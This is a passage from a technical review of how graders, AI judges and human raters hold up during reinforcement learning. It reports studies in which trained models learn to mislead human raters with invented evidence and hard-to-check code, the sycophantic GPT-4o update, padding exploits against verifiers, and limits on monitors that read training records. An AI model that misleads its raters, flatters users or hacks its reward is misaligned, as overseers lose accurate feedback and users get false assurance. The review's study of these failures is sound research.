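The two comparisons agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, reasoning judges trained only with reinforcement learning tended to produce policies that the reference judge ultimately rated poorly. The judges that did best in each comparison worked like the reference judge. When the reference gave only an answer, answer-only judges did best, and when it reasoned, judges that had learned to imitate its reasoning did best. A policy trained with a judge that resembles the reference may learn to give answers that mislead both judges. Raychev and colleagues raise a version of this possibility for their own results but don't test it.

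### A judge that stayed accurate

Some judges stay accurate during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with a judge of about 26 billion parameters that never saw the correct answers. The judge estimates the probability that an answer is correct. To *calibrate* these estimates, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct, the researchers adjusted them using two numbers fitted to 1,024 labeled answers from four other models. They kept those numbers fixed during training.

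An answer key recorded whether each of the policy's 25,600 sampled answers was correct, without affecting the reward. The researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by score and computed the *expected calibration error*:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\text{average score}_b - \text{share correct}_b\,\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. The calibrated judge's error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 in a separate run with a more ordinary judge built on the same model. Throughout the 100 training steps, the calibrated judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of answers that were correct, with no sign of reward hacking. The policy's score on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key was the reward and 72.8% when rewards were random.

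This is evidence that a test on other models' answers can carry over to a new policy. It doesn't show that calibration prevented hacking, because the ordinary judge wasn't hacked either. The ordinary judge's average score stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below the true figure, and the policy it trained reached 75.5%, too close to 76.8% to distinguish with a single run. The judge was also about 15 times the size of the policy, and training lasted only 100 steps, whereas the decline on HealthBench in the rubric study began only after step 200.

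Changing the prompts worsened the judge's calibration more than training did. When Agnihotri and Kapoor used only problems that the initial policy mostly failed, the judge's average probability of correctness was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that it judged correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout that run. The policy still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained on the same problems with the answer key. The researchers suggest recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems, but they haven't yet tested this.

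### Retraining the grader during training

If a grader fails because the policy's answers have changed, a developer can retrain the grader on the new answers. The developer also needs new information about which of those answers are good, because a grader trained only on its own verdicts will tend to repeat its mistakes.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, took that information from the outcomes of tasks. Their agents operated a computer or played a text-based game, and a reward model marked each step +1 or −1 in three separate evaluations. The reward for a step was

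$$R = O + \bar S$$

where $O$ is +1 if the agent completed the task and −1 if it failed, and $\bar S$ is the average of the three marks. The reward model earned $R \cdot S$ for each mark $S$. Since $\bar S$ always lies between −1 and 1, $R$ never has the opposite sign to $O$, so this reward never favors a mark that contradicts the outcome. But the update compares the three marks with one another. If all three are wrong in the same way, the reward model learns nothing from that step.

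Retraining the reward model raised the agent's success rate in both settings. In the game, the success rate was 51.1% with a frozen reward model and 55.6% with one that kept learning, while the reward model's accuracy on individual steps rose from 47.0% to 52.4%. On computer tasks, the success rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.6%. A program can check the outcomes of these tasks, which is usually not possible for open-ended writing or medical advice.

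Retraining can also make a grader worse. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that in an experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, the accuracy of a reward model with simple online updates quickly fell to about chance. The policy ended up worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. Either of two methods for balancing the updates prevented the collapse, and using both worked best.

One possible cause is an imbalance in the reward model's training examples, since a policy produces fewer failures as it improves. Wang and colleagues prove that, in their system, tasks that are much too easy or too hard concentrate the reward model's training on one kind of verdict. They therefore adjusted task difficulty during training, which raised the agent's success rate in the game further, to 60.2%.

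The policy's update rule also matters, so a collapse during joint training doesn't always mean that the grader has failed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating a reward model on new preference labels and updating the policy. It reports that earlier methods of this kind improved for a number of batches and then collapsed. A small change to the policy's update rule prevented this without the performance loss that came with a lower learning rate.

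Updating a grader just before it scores can also reduce the time it spends out of date. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model to write critiques and uses a second model to grade them. At each step, the grader first learns from critiques of examples that come with human feedback, then scores critiques of the other examples. The grader therefore keeps learning from human judgments throughout training, but a developer who tested it at the start would be using a different grader at every step.

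## Human raters judging models trained on their approval

Reward models learn from people's preferences, and researchers often check AI judges against people's verdicts. Both practices work less well if people judge some models' answers more accurately than others'. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this difference in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to grade a model's answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which.

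### The same raters, before and after training

One task used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program was correct if it passed all of its problem's tests.

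For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B against two reward models in separate runs. One was a task-specific model trained on people's assessments of similar arguments, and the other was a general model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B and rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

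The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts. They judged both models' answers to 250 questions per task, and nobody saw the same question twice.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Rater error rate | False positive rate |
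|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so the models became more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen and colleagues measured the false positive rates only on questions that both models got wrong, so a different mix of questions can't explain the increase.

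With the task-specific reward model, the raters ended up less accurate than a coin flip. If about half of the answers were correct, Youden's index J is 1 minus twice the error rate, so J fell from about 0.14 to −0.17. A negative J means the raters approved wrong answers more often than correct ones.

The raters used the full three minutes on both models' arguments and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), so they hadn't become careless. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, which means the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

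The raters' explanations suggest that training made the model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. The initial model's arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The initial model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

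Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Accuracy improved, and the raters' false positive rate rose much less. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore probably caused most of the increase.

### A dispute about the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found problems in the reading task. The reward models scored arguments without access to the passage, so they could reward persuasive writing but couldn't check it against the text. The code also cut the passages to 482 tokens before giving them to the policy. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The policy could therefore learn to write persuasively but had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

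The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, using the newer Llama 3.1, full passages for both models and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they restored the missing-information problems but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The original result seems to depend on the model or prompt as well as on the shortened passages.

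Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that common training software also shortens texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The second argument is only partly convincing, because their raters could see the passage and check at least some of it.

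The programming result is harder to dismiss. The code truncated about a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, and they didn't repeat the programming training.

The critics didn't repeat the human ratings. Their objections weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but they don't change how well people judged these models' answers. The experiment is still good evidence that the same raters can be much less accurate when judging one model's answers than another's.

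Later work supports the proposed mechanism, though with weaker evidence about people. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. A larger language model played the customer and rated the advice before it was told whether the product met the customer's needs. Ratings rose during training, but the customer's true benefit fell below zero, which means buying nothing would have been better. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had the required 8K resolution when neither did. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of answers got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, while misleading language also became more common. The ratings measure satisfaction, so they don't show whether raters became worse at recognizing false statements.

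### The GPT-4o update

Companies also collect ratings from the public, who usually have no instructions or answer key. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their feedback probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

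The problem got through testing. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the model because of the users' positive reactions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and began reversing it three days later.

The trial users' approval was a poor check because it could share the bias of the thumbs-up ratings used in training. If people like agreeable answers, a model trained to be agreeable will also do well in a trial that asks whether people like it. A thumbs-down can still be informative, and OpenAI says it usually means something went wrong. The company combined several changes and doesn't give results for a version without the new reward, so we can't tell from this case how much of the problem user feedback caused.

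### The Llama 4 leaderboard variant

In the same month, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, but the score came from an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the released model ranked 32nd a week after the announcement.

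In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The variant's answers in them were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

The 30-place gap may overstate the difference, since many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores. Style also explains only some of the variant's success. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the variant fell from second to fifth. *Sentiment Control*, a later analysis by the leaderboard's operators, found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The variant also dropped in the ranking when the operators adjusted for style, tone and emojis. The analysis is observational, so the very positive answers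 may also have been better in other ways.

Developers can also raise their scores by testing many versions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. Keeping the highest-scoring variant is a form of best-of-N that selects among models instead of answers, with voters as the grader. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only because of random variation in the votes, the highest score would be about two standard deviations too high on average.

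Training on the site's data helps too. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of that data in the training mix from 0% to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

The Llama case shows that the rating of one version of a model can be a poor guide to another version with almost the same name. It doesn't show that voters made more mistakes on the variant, because there is no true reward to compare their votes with. They may have reported their preferences accurately.

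### How people differ from AI judges

A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Wen and colleagues gave their human raters three minutes, so the raters couldn't read everything and had to rely partly on the model's argument to decide where to look. A model can exploit this by quoting selectively. An AI judge can process the whole passage, though it may still misjudge the argument.

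Fatigue could add to the problem, because people may become less careful over a long shift, while an AI judge's weights and instructions stay the same however many answers it judges. A short, well-paid test could therefore overstate how accurate the same people would be in routine work. Wen and colleagues don't report whether their raters got worse over a session.

The policy also usually gets its rewards from a reward model rather than directly from people, so it can fool people only if what works on the reward model also works on them. This happened in the programming experiment, where faulty programs passed tests that raters wrote after training ended. A developer who finds that a reward model has become less accurate on the policy's answers should therefore check the raters' accuracy too, since their corrections may no longer be reliable.

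Expertise may help, as the GPT-4o testers' doubts suggest. But Wen and colleagues didn't compare their experienced readers and programmers with more or less skilled raters, and they didn't vary the time limit, so their results can't show whether a developer should pay for better raters or for more time per answer.

Raters also disagree with one another. In the programming task, two raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63. The raters' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the training reward, which checked only the two easiest tests, but at only 0.49 with true correctness. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found that most major RLHF papers give no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

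As with panels of AI judges, adding raters doesn't correct a shared weakness and can make the result worse. Suppose each rater has a 58.5% chance of being wrong about any given answer, as in the worst case above, and they err independently. A majority vote of three would then be wrong about 63% of the time.

Measuring raters again for each model is affordable if correct answers are already available. At Wen and colleagues' pay rates and time limits, 250 verdicts take at most 12.5 hours and $750 for reading comprehension questions, or about 42 hours and $2,250 for programs. If half of the answers are wrong, the margin of error on the false positive rate is about ±9 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect the increases in the table but would miss a small one. Without an answer key, the developer must also pay experts to establish the correct answers and trust that the trained model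 doesn't fool them too.

### Giving raters help

AI systems can help people find mistakes. A *critique* model points out possible flaws in an answer, and in a *debate* two models argue for different answers while a person decides. Wen and colleagues note that most research on these methods hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, though a 2022 study of critiques by Saunders and colleagues had. Wen's raters had no AI help, so we don't know whether it would have restored their accuracy.

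Suppose a critique model flags some wrong answers, and raters reject everything it flags. To bring the false positive rate for the trained models back to its earlier level, the critique model would have to flag between 33% and 38% of the wrong answers that raters would otherwise have accepted. It would also have to leave most correct answers unflagged, since raters would reject any it flagged.

A developer couldn't tell from the critique model's average accuracy whether it would catch the errors that people miss, which are the ones that still need catching. As described earlier, AI verifiers can also catch most of one model's errors and few of another's. If the critique model has the same blind spots as the policy, raters could even become more confident in a wrong answer because the critique model didn't flag it. The developer therefore has to test raters and the critique model together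 on the policy's own answers.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studies how human and AI raters can work together to check facts in AI-generated sentences. It uses confidence to decide which rater to rely on, and compares ten forms of AI assistance for the human raters. It also cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people have more trouble improving on the AI's work when the AI is already more accurate than they are. Dividing the work by confidence carries a risk, because a confidence score that is reliable for one model's sentences may not be reliable for another's.

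Liang and colleagues help the rater by showing the likely consequences of following the advice. In their shopping task, a language model serving as a *world model* simulates whether the chosen product meets the customer's needs, and the customer sees the result before rating the chatbot. Training on these later ratings raised satisfaction and true benefit. In an online study with real users, the resulting chatbots also led to better outcomes and higher satisfaction than chatbots trained on immediate ratings.

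The simulation can make mistakes, but Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort it, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product. This removes one way of misleading the rater. Training will still reward the chatbot for recommending certain products if the simulation wrongly shows that they satisfy customers.

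## How to test a grader on a particular model

A developer can find out how a grader treats a particular model by testing it on that model's answers. The test has to cover more than accuracy, because a run can also fail when the grader gives nearly every answer the same score, or when the model discovers an error that was too rare to notice at the start. A practical procedure has seven steps:

1. Sample answers from the initial policy to the training prompts, with the instructions and settings that training will use.
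2. Get labels for a random subset from a source that is independent of the grader.
3. Estimate the false positive and false negative rates, with confidence intervals.
4. Measure the reward variance and the share of groups in which every answer gets the same score.
5. Take the highest-scoring of N answers to each prompt, and check whether these winners keep improving as N rises.
6. Train for a short time and label some of the answers along the way.
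7. Repeat steps 1 to 5 at later checkpoints.

Sampling from the policy avoids the problem behind the coverage bound, because the tested answers come from the same distribution as the ones the grader will score. This holds only until training changes the policy, so steps 5 to 7 are needed. A developer with preference pairs can also use the sampled answers to compute harm-aware accuracy.

### What a small sample can show

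Sampling a few answers per prompt can reveal where a grader's errors will appear. Before training on the Python exercises, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model. It ran each program against the original tests and against a much larger set. It defined an exercise's "leakiness" as the share of programs that failed the larger set among those that passed the original tests.

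During training, leakier exercises tended to have more false positives among their rewarded programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 216 exercises. For two other models, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70. On exercises with any measured leakiness, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The sample predicted where the errors would occur, but it didn't predict how much harm they would do, and in this case they did very little.

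The larger test set was also an imperfect source of labels. It rejected 2,821 of the programs that the original tests rewarded, but a detailed audit confirmed only 47.6% of these as wrong. In the other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, required a different convention or ran into time limits. An early version of the audit put the figure at 68.8%.

Labeling errors matter most when the grader is accurate. Suppose the grader accepts 1,000 answers, 10 of which are wrong. If the labelers catch all 10 but also mark 2% of the correct answers as wrong, they will flag about 30 answers, about 20 of which are correct. Rechecking every answer on which the labelers and the grader disagree would remove most of these false alarms, but it wouldn't find errors that both missed.

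### How many answers to label

If a grader accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers, the chance that it rejects all of $n$ independent wrong answers is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a test with no false positives:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 wrong answers, the limit is about 1%. If the model is right 70% of the time, the developer must label about 1,000 answers to find 300 wrong ones.

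When the test finds errors, the developer can estimate the error rate directly. If a grader accepts 30 of 300 wrong answers, its false positive rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 14%. If it also rejects 30 of 300 correct answers, Youden's index J is 0.80, plus or minus 0.05.

These calculations assume independent answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same prompt, although the prompts' difficulty may explain part of it. By the formula given earlier for correlated judges, those eight answers count as about 1.7 independent ones. A test of 304 wrong answers to 38 prompts would then count as about 65 independent answers, and finding no errors would only show that the error rate is probably below about 5%. Taking one answer from each of 300 prompts avoids this problem.

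An average can also hide a few very bad prompts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* had only four passing programs in its sample for one exercise. None were false positives, but the 95% interval for that exercise's leakiness still extended to 60%.

Rare exploits are much harder to find. The table shows the chance that at least one appears in a random sample, and how many to expect in a run of 500,000 answers if the model's behavior doesn't change.

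| Exploit's share of answers | Chance of appearing in 300 | In 3,000 | In 30,000 | Expected in 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 5 |

A test of 300 answers will therefore probably miss an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 answers, but training could reward it about 50 times, or many more if training makes it more common. The model still may not learn it. Before Lyu and colleagues planted bad habits in their model, it gave meaningless answers about this rarely and never exploited the judge.

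A tester who knows the exact wording of a trick can compute how likely the model is to produce it without waiting for it to appear, because the model assigns a probability to any text. For behavior with no fixed wording, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each query in a small test is to trigger the behavior, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to much larger numbers of queries. Such forecasts assume that later queries resemble the tested ones. The model also changes during training, so a forecast for the initial policy could be far too low.

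### Imitating training with best-of-N

Best-of-N finds some rare errors with far fewer labels because, like training, it favors high-scoring answers. Suppose an exploit makes up one in 10,000 answers and always gets the highest score. If the developer samples 1,000 answers to each of 300 prompts, about 9.5% of the prompts will have at least one exploit, and best-of-N will select it. The developer labels only the 300 selected answers and can expect about 29 exploits among them. However, the model has to write 300,000 answers, and the grader has to score them all.

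The developer should plot the winners' labeled quality against N. If the grader's scores keep rising while labeled quality falls, the developer has found overoptimization without training the model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites an experiment in which best-of-N reproduced the inflated scores that came from training against an AI judge.

Best-of-N can imitate only a limited amount of training. Its KL divergence from the original policy is at most

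$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 1.8 for N = 16, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Each further unit takes nearly three times as many samples, so a long run without a KL penalty can easily move further than best-of-N can.

The method also works less well with a pass-or-fail verifier. All accepted answers have the same score, so a larger N doesn't favor exploits over correct answers. The method can still expose the verifier's errors on problems the model almost never solves, since most accepted answers to those problems may be wrong.

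Good results at a small N can be misleading. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the Llama-based reward models were the best at picking from 16 answers but worked poorly for training. Gupta and Joshi also cite a theoretical result that small-scale measurements can't predict the highest accuracy a model could reach with an imperfect verifier. That maximum depends on how many correct answers the verifier accepts when its cutoff is strict enough to exclude almost all wrong ones.

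### Running a pilot

Unlike best-of-N, a pilot run includes answers that become likely only after the model has changed, as well as the effect of the gaps between scores. A few steps are enough to estimate how often groups are tied, but finding exploits can take much longer. In the experiments with artificially biased judges, the earliest exploitation began at step 68, so a 60-step pilot would have missed all of it.

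Pilot runs can also miss a problem by chance. If half of all runs collapse, as in the ten-seed experiment described earlier, there is a 12.5% chance that none of three pilots will collapse.

A failed pilot doesn't prove that the grader is bad. Wang and colleagues, who developed the reward test for gridworlds and simulated robots, point out that unstable training can make a good reward look poor and that reward hacking can make a flawed one look good. If a trusted reward exists for even a small set of prompts, a comparison run with it helps separate these causes.

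At later checkpoints, random samples may again contain few of the important errors, so it is more informative to label answers or rubric items that have only recently started to earn credit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric study, new credits were wrong much more often than the judges' initial verdicts.

### Testing the verifier without the policy

Part of the test may not need the model being trained. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. The model is given a list of access rules and a request from an AI agent, and explains why the rules allow or block the request. There are 124,416 possible requests, which differ in ten features such as the tool, the user's role and whether the data contain passwords.

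The program checks all of them to find every *minimal sufficient reason* for a decision, which is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, with no feature that could be left out. An explanation has high precision if the features it cites belong to such reasons, and high recall if it cites one of the reasons in full. The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

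Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven kinds of faulty verifier:

- The outcome-only verifier checks the stated decision and ignores the reasons.
- The sufficiency verifier checks how far the cited features guarantee the decision, but not whether they are all relevant.
- The recall-only verifier leaves out precision.
- The noisy verifier randomly misreads whether the explanation cites each feature.
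- The coarse verifier can't tell related features apart.
- The stale verifier has one access rule missing.
- The AI judge replaces the program that identifies the cited features.

The audit of each verifier used prewritten explanations and no answers from the policy. Templates produced six kinds of explanation for each of 60 requests, including a faithful one, one that cited every feature and one that cited only irrelevant features. The *selection error* is the probability that the verifier gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with ties counting as half. The *signed gap* is the average of the verifier's score minus the true reward. A verifier is *optimistic* if its gap is positive and *pessimistic* if its gap is negative.

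Another measurement, which requires a policy, is the share of training steps in which the scores within a group differ, so that the model can learn something. A short pilot can estimate this share, though the table gives figures for whole runs. Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with each verifier. With the exact verifier, the true reward rose from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and to 0.905 in another.

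| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps with an update | Final true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 55%, 66% | 0.667, 0.639 | Hacked |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 50% | 0.692 | Hacked |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 9% | 0.714 | Starved |
| 5% noise | 0.080 | −0.027 | 100% | 0.821 | Diluted |
| 15% noise | 0.192 | −0.060 | 100% | 0.678, 0.648 | Diluted |
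| 30% noise | 0.351 | −0.117 | 100% | 0.641 | Diluted |
| Stale | 0.066 | −0.083 | 89%, 97% | 0.875, 0.840 | Harmless |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 94%, 92% | 0.844, 0.806 | Harmless |
| AI judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 83% | 0.865 | Harmless |

The model hacked the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by padding its explanations with irrelevant features. With the outcome-only verifier, nearly every explanation stated the right decision and got full marks, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. Noise weakened the training signal without rewarding any particular trick. The stale verifier scored the trained model's explanations far too low, but this did no harm because it still mostly ranked them correctly.

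The AI judge's scores during training looked too generous, so the researchers informally expected the model to hack it. But the audit had found few ranking errors and a pessimistic gap, and the run with the judge ended about level with the run that used the exact verifier.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarize the results with a formula. If $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps with an update, the loss of true reward compared with the exact verifier is roughly

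$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

with $\beta = 1.81$ for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, this gives 0.207, and the actual loss was 0.204. For the outcome-only verifier, it gives only 0.07, less than half of the actual 0.158.

The formula was fitted after these runs, so its close fit isn't a successful prediction. The difference between the two values of $\beta$ also depends on multiplying by $u$. The sufficiency, recall-only and 15% noise verifiers had nearly the same selection error, and each did between 0.18 and 0.23 of total damage. The optimistic ones did as much damage in fewer updates.

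#### What failed to replicate

The researchers registered most of their predictions, then repeated the experiment with different software, two models and several training setups. The broad pattern held. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The recall-only verifier lowered it even more, as expected of an optimistic verifier with a high selection error. In the repeat with the setup closest to the original, the sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward by 0.083, the recall-only verifier by 0.122, and 15% noise by only 0.018.

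The amount of damage did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier caused an average loss of 0.218 in the original runs, but losses of only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. In one setup, the original formula predicted a loss of 0.311, but the actual loss was 0.084. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether the size of the trained part of the network, its numerical precision or the compression of the base model explained the difference, and none did.

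The model being trained also affected whether hacking occurred. With Phi-3.5-mini, the damage from the sufficiency verifier was at first an insignificant 0.017, but it rose to 0.087 after longer fine-tuning made the same model better at the task. On 14 real access policies, the audit gave similar results for the main verifiers, but the task was so easy that even the exact verifier produced no update in 85 of 150 steps, and none of the differences in damage were distinguishable from zero.

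This is good evidence that a developer can reject some verifiers before sampling from any policy. An audit of this kind can show that a verifier rewards padding, for example, but not whether a particular model will learn to pad, how quickly, or how much damage will follow. It also depends on which flaws the tester thinks to include. The sufficiency verifier would have looked much better if none of the prewritten explanations had contained padding. The researchers could compute selection error exactly only because they had the true reward.

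### Why training records aren't enough

Developers record every answer, score and update during training, but Moya and colleagues prove that no method can reliably spot exploited errors from these records without more labels.

Two hypothetical training runs start with the same model and use the same prompts, verifier and random choices. Every answer that the verifier accepts is correct in one run, while some accepted answers are wrong in the other. Both runs produce the same first answer, and the verifier gives it the same score, which leads to the same update. The same happens at every later step, so the two training records are identical.

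A monitor with access only to the record is therefore equally likely to raise the alarm in both worlds. If it detects the errors in one world 90% of the time, it also gives a false alarm 90% of the time in the other. Even when errors are known to exist, for any accepted answer there is a possible world in which the monitor has at least a 50% chance of labeling it incorrectly.

The same reasoning limits attempts to fix the training. Some methods, including a KL penalty, use only the record to make some accepted answers less likely. Because the record is consistent with those answers being either errors or correct, no such method can guarantee fewer errors without risking making correct answers less likely too.

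The proof assumes that developers know nothing about which answers are correct beyond what is in the record, but in practice they often know something. They can be sure that a program is cheating if it overwrites its own tests, so a monitor that looks for this can work. The warning sign that Mahmoud and colleagues found in their policies could also be useful on similar tasks, but the proof implies that it can't be reliable on every task.

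#### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues use *audits*, trusted labels for some of the accepted answers, to correct the training. Their method computes the change in the model that would most reduce the probability of the audited errors. It then removes the part of this change that would alter the total share of accepted answers. If $g$ is the gradient of the acceptance rate and $h$ is the gradient of the probability of audited errors, the correction is

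$$u = -\lambda \left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Accepted answers are either correct or errors, and the correction leaves their total unchanged to begin with. Any probability it takes from the errors therefore goes to correct answers. The guarantee assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, that the audits cover every error the policy makes, and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push toward errors.

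In the digit-replacement experiment described earlier, auditing all the accepted answers brought accuracy to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them worked almost as well. A program could do the auditing in that task. If a run produces 500,000 answers and half are accepted, auditing a quarter of the accepted ones would take 62,500 labels, far more than the test procedure needs.

Random audits can reduce the number of answers a developer has to check. If each accepted answer has a known chance of being audited, the developer weights each error found by one divided by that chance. An error in an answer that had a 1% chance of being audited counts 100 times, to account for errors in the answers nobody checked. The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. A developer can use the same weighting when testing a grader, for example by labeling all of the highest-scoring answers and a random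 5% of the rest.

### Getting more from a few labels

Repeating the test at each checkpoint requires new labels, and an AI judge can make them go further. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) accepts that judges are biased and uses a small set of human labels to measure and subtract the bias. For pass-or-fail verdicts, *prediction-powered inference* estimates the true share of correct answers as

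$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of a large sample that the judge accepts, and the sum covers $m$ separate answers that have both a verdict $\hat Y$ and a trusted label $Y$. If the judge accepts 55% of 10,000 answers, and its acceptance rate on the labeled answers is 5 points too high, the estimate is 50%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. With 300 labels, the estimate's margin of error is about ±4.5 percentage points. Without the judge, the same labels would give ±5.7, and it would take about 480 labels to reach ±4.5.

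A worse judge can make the estimate less precise than the labels alone, so a refinement called PPI++ gives unreliable judges less weight. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends using a judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and calls a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. At 0.4, even unlimited judge scores make each label only as informative as about 1.7 labels without a judge. Arawjo's software gives no results with fewer than 15 labels.

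Arawjo also warns against running significance tests directly on judge scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge with a small bias can make a nonexistent difference look statistically certain.

#### Labels from another model

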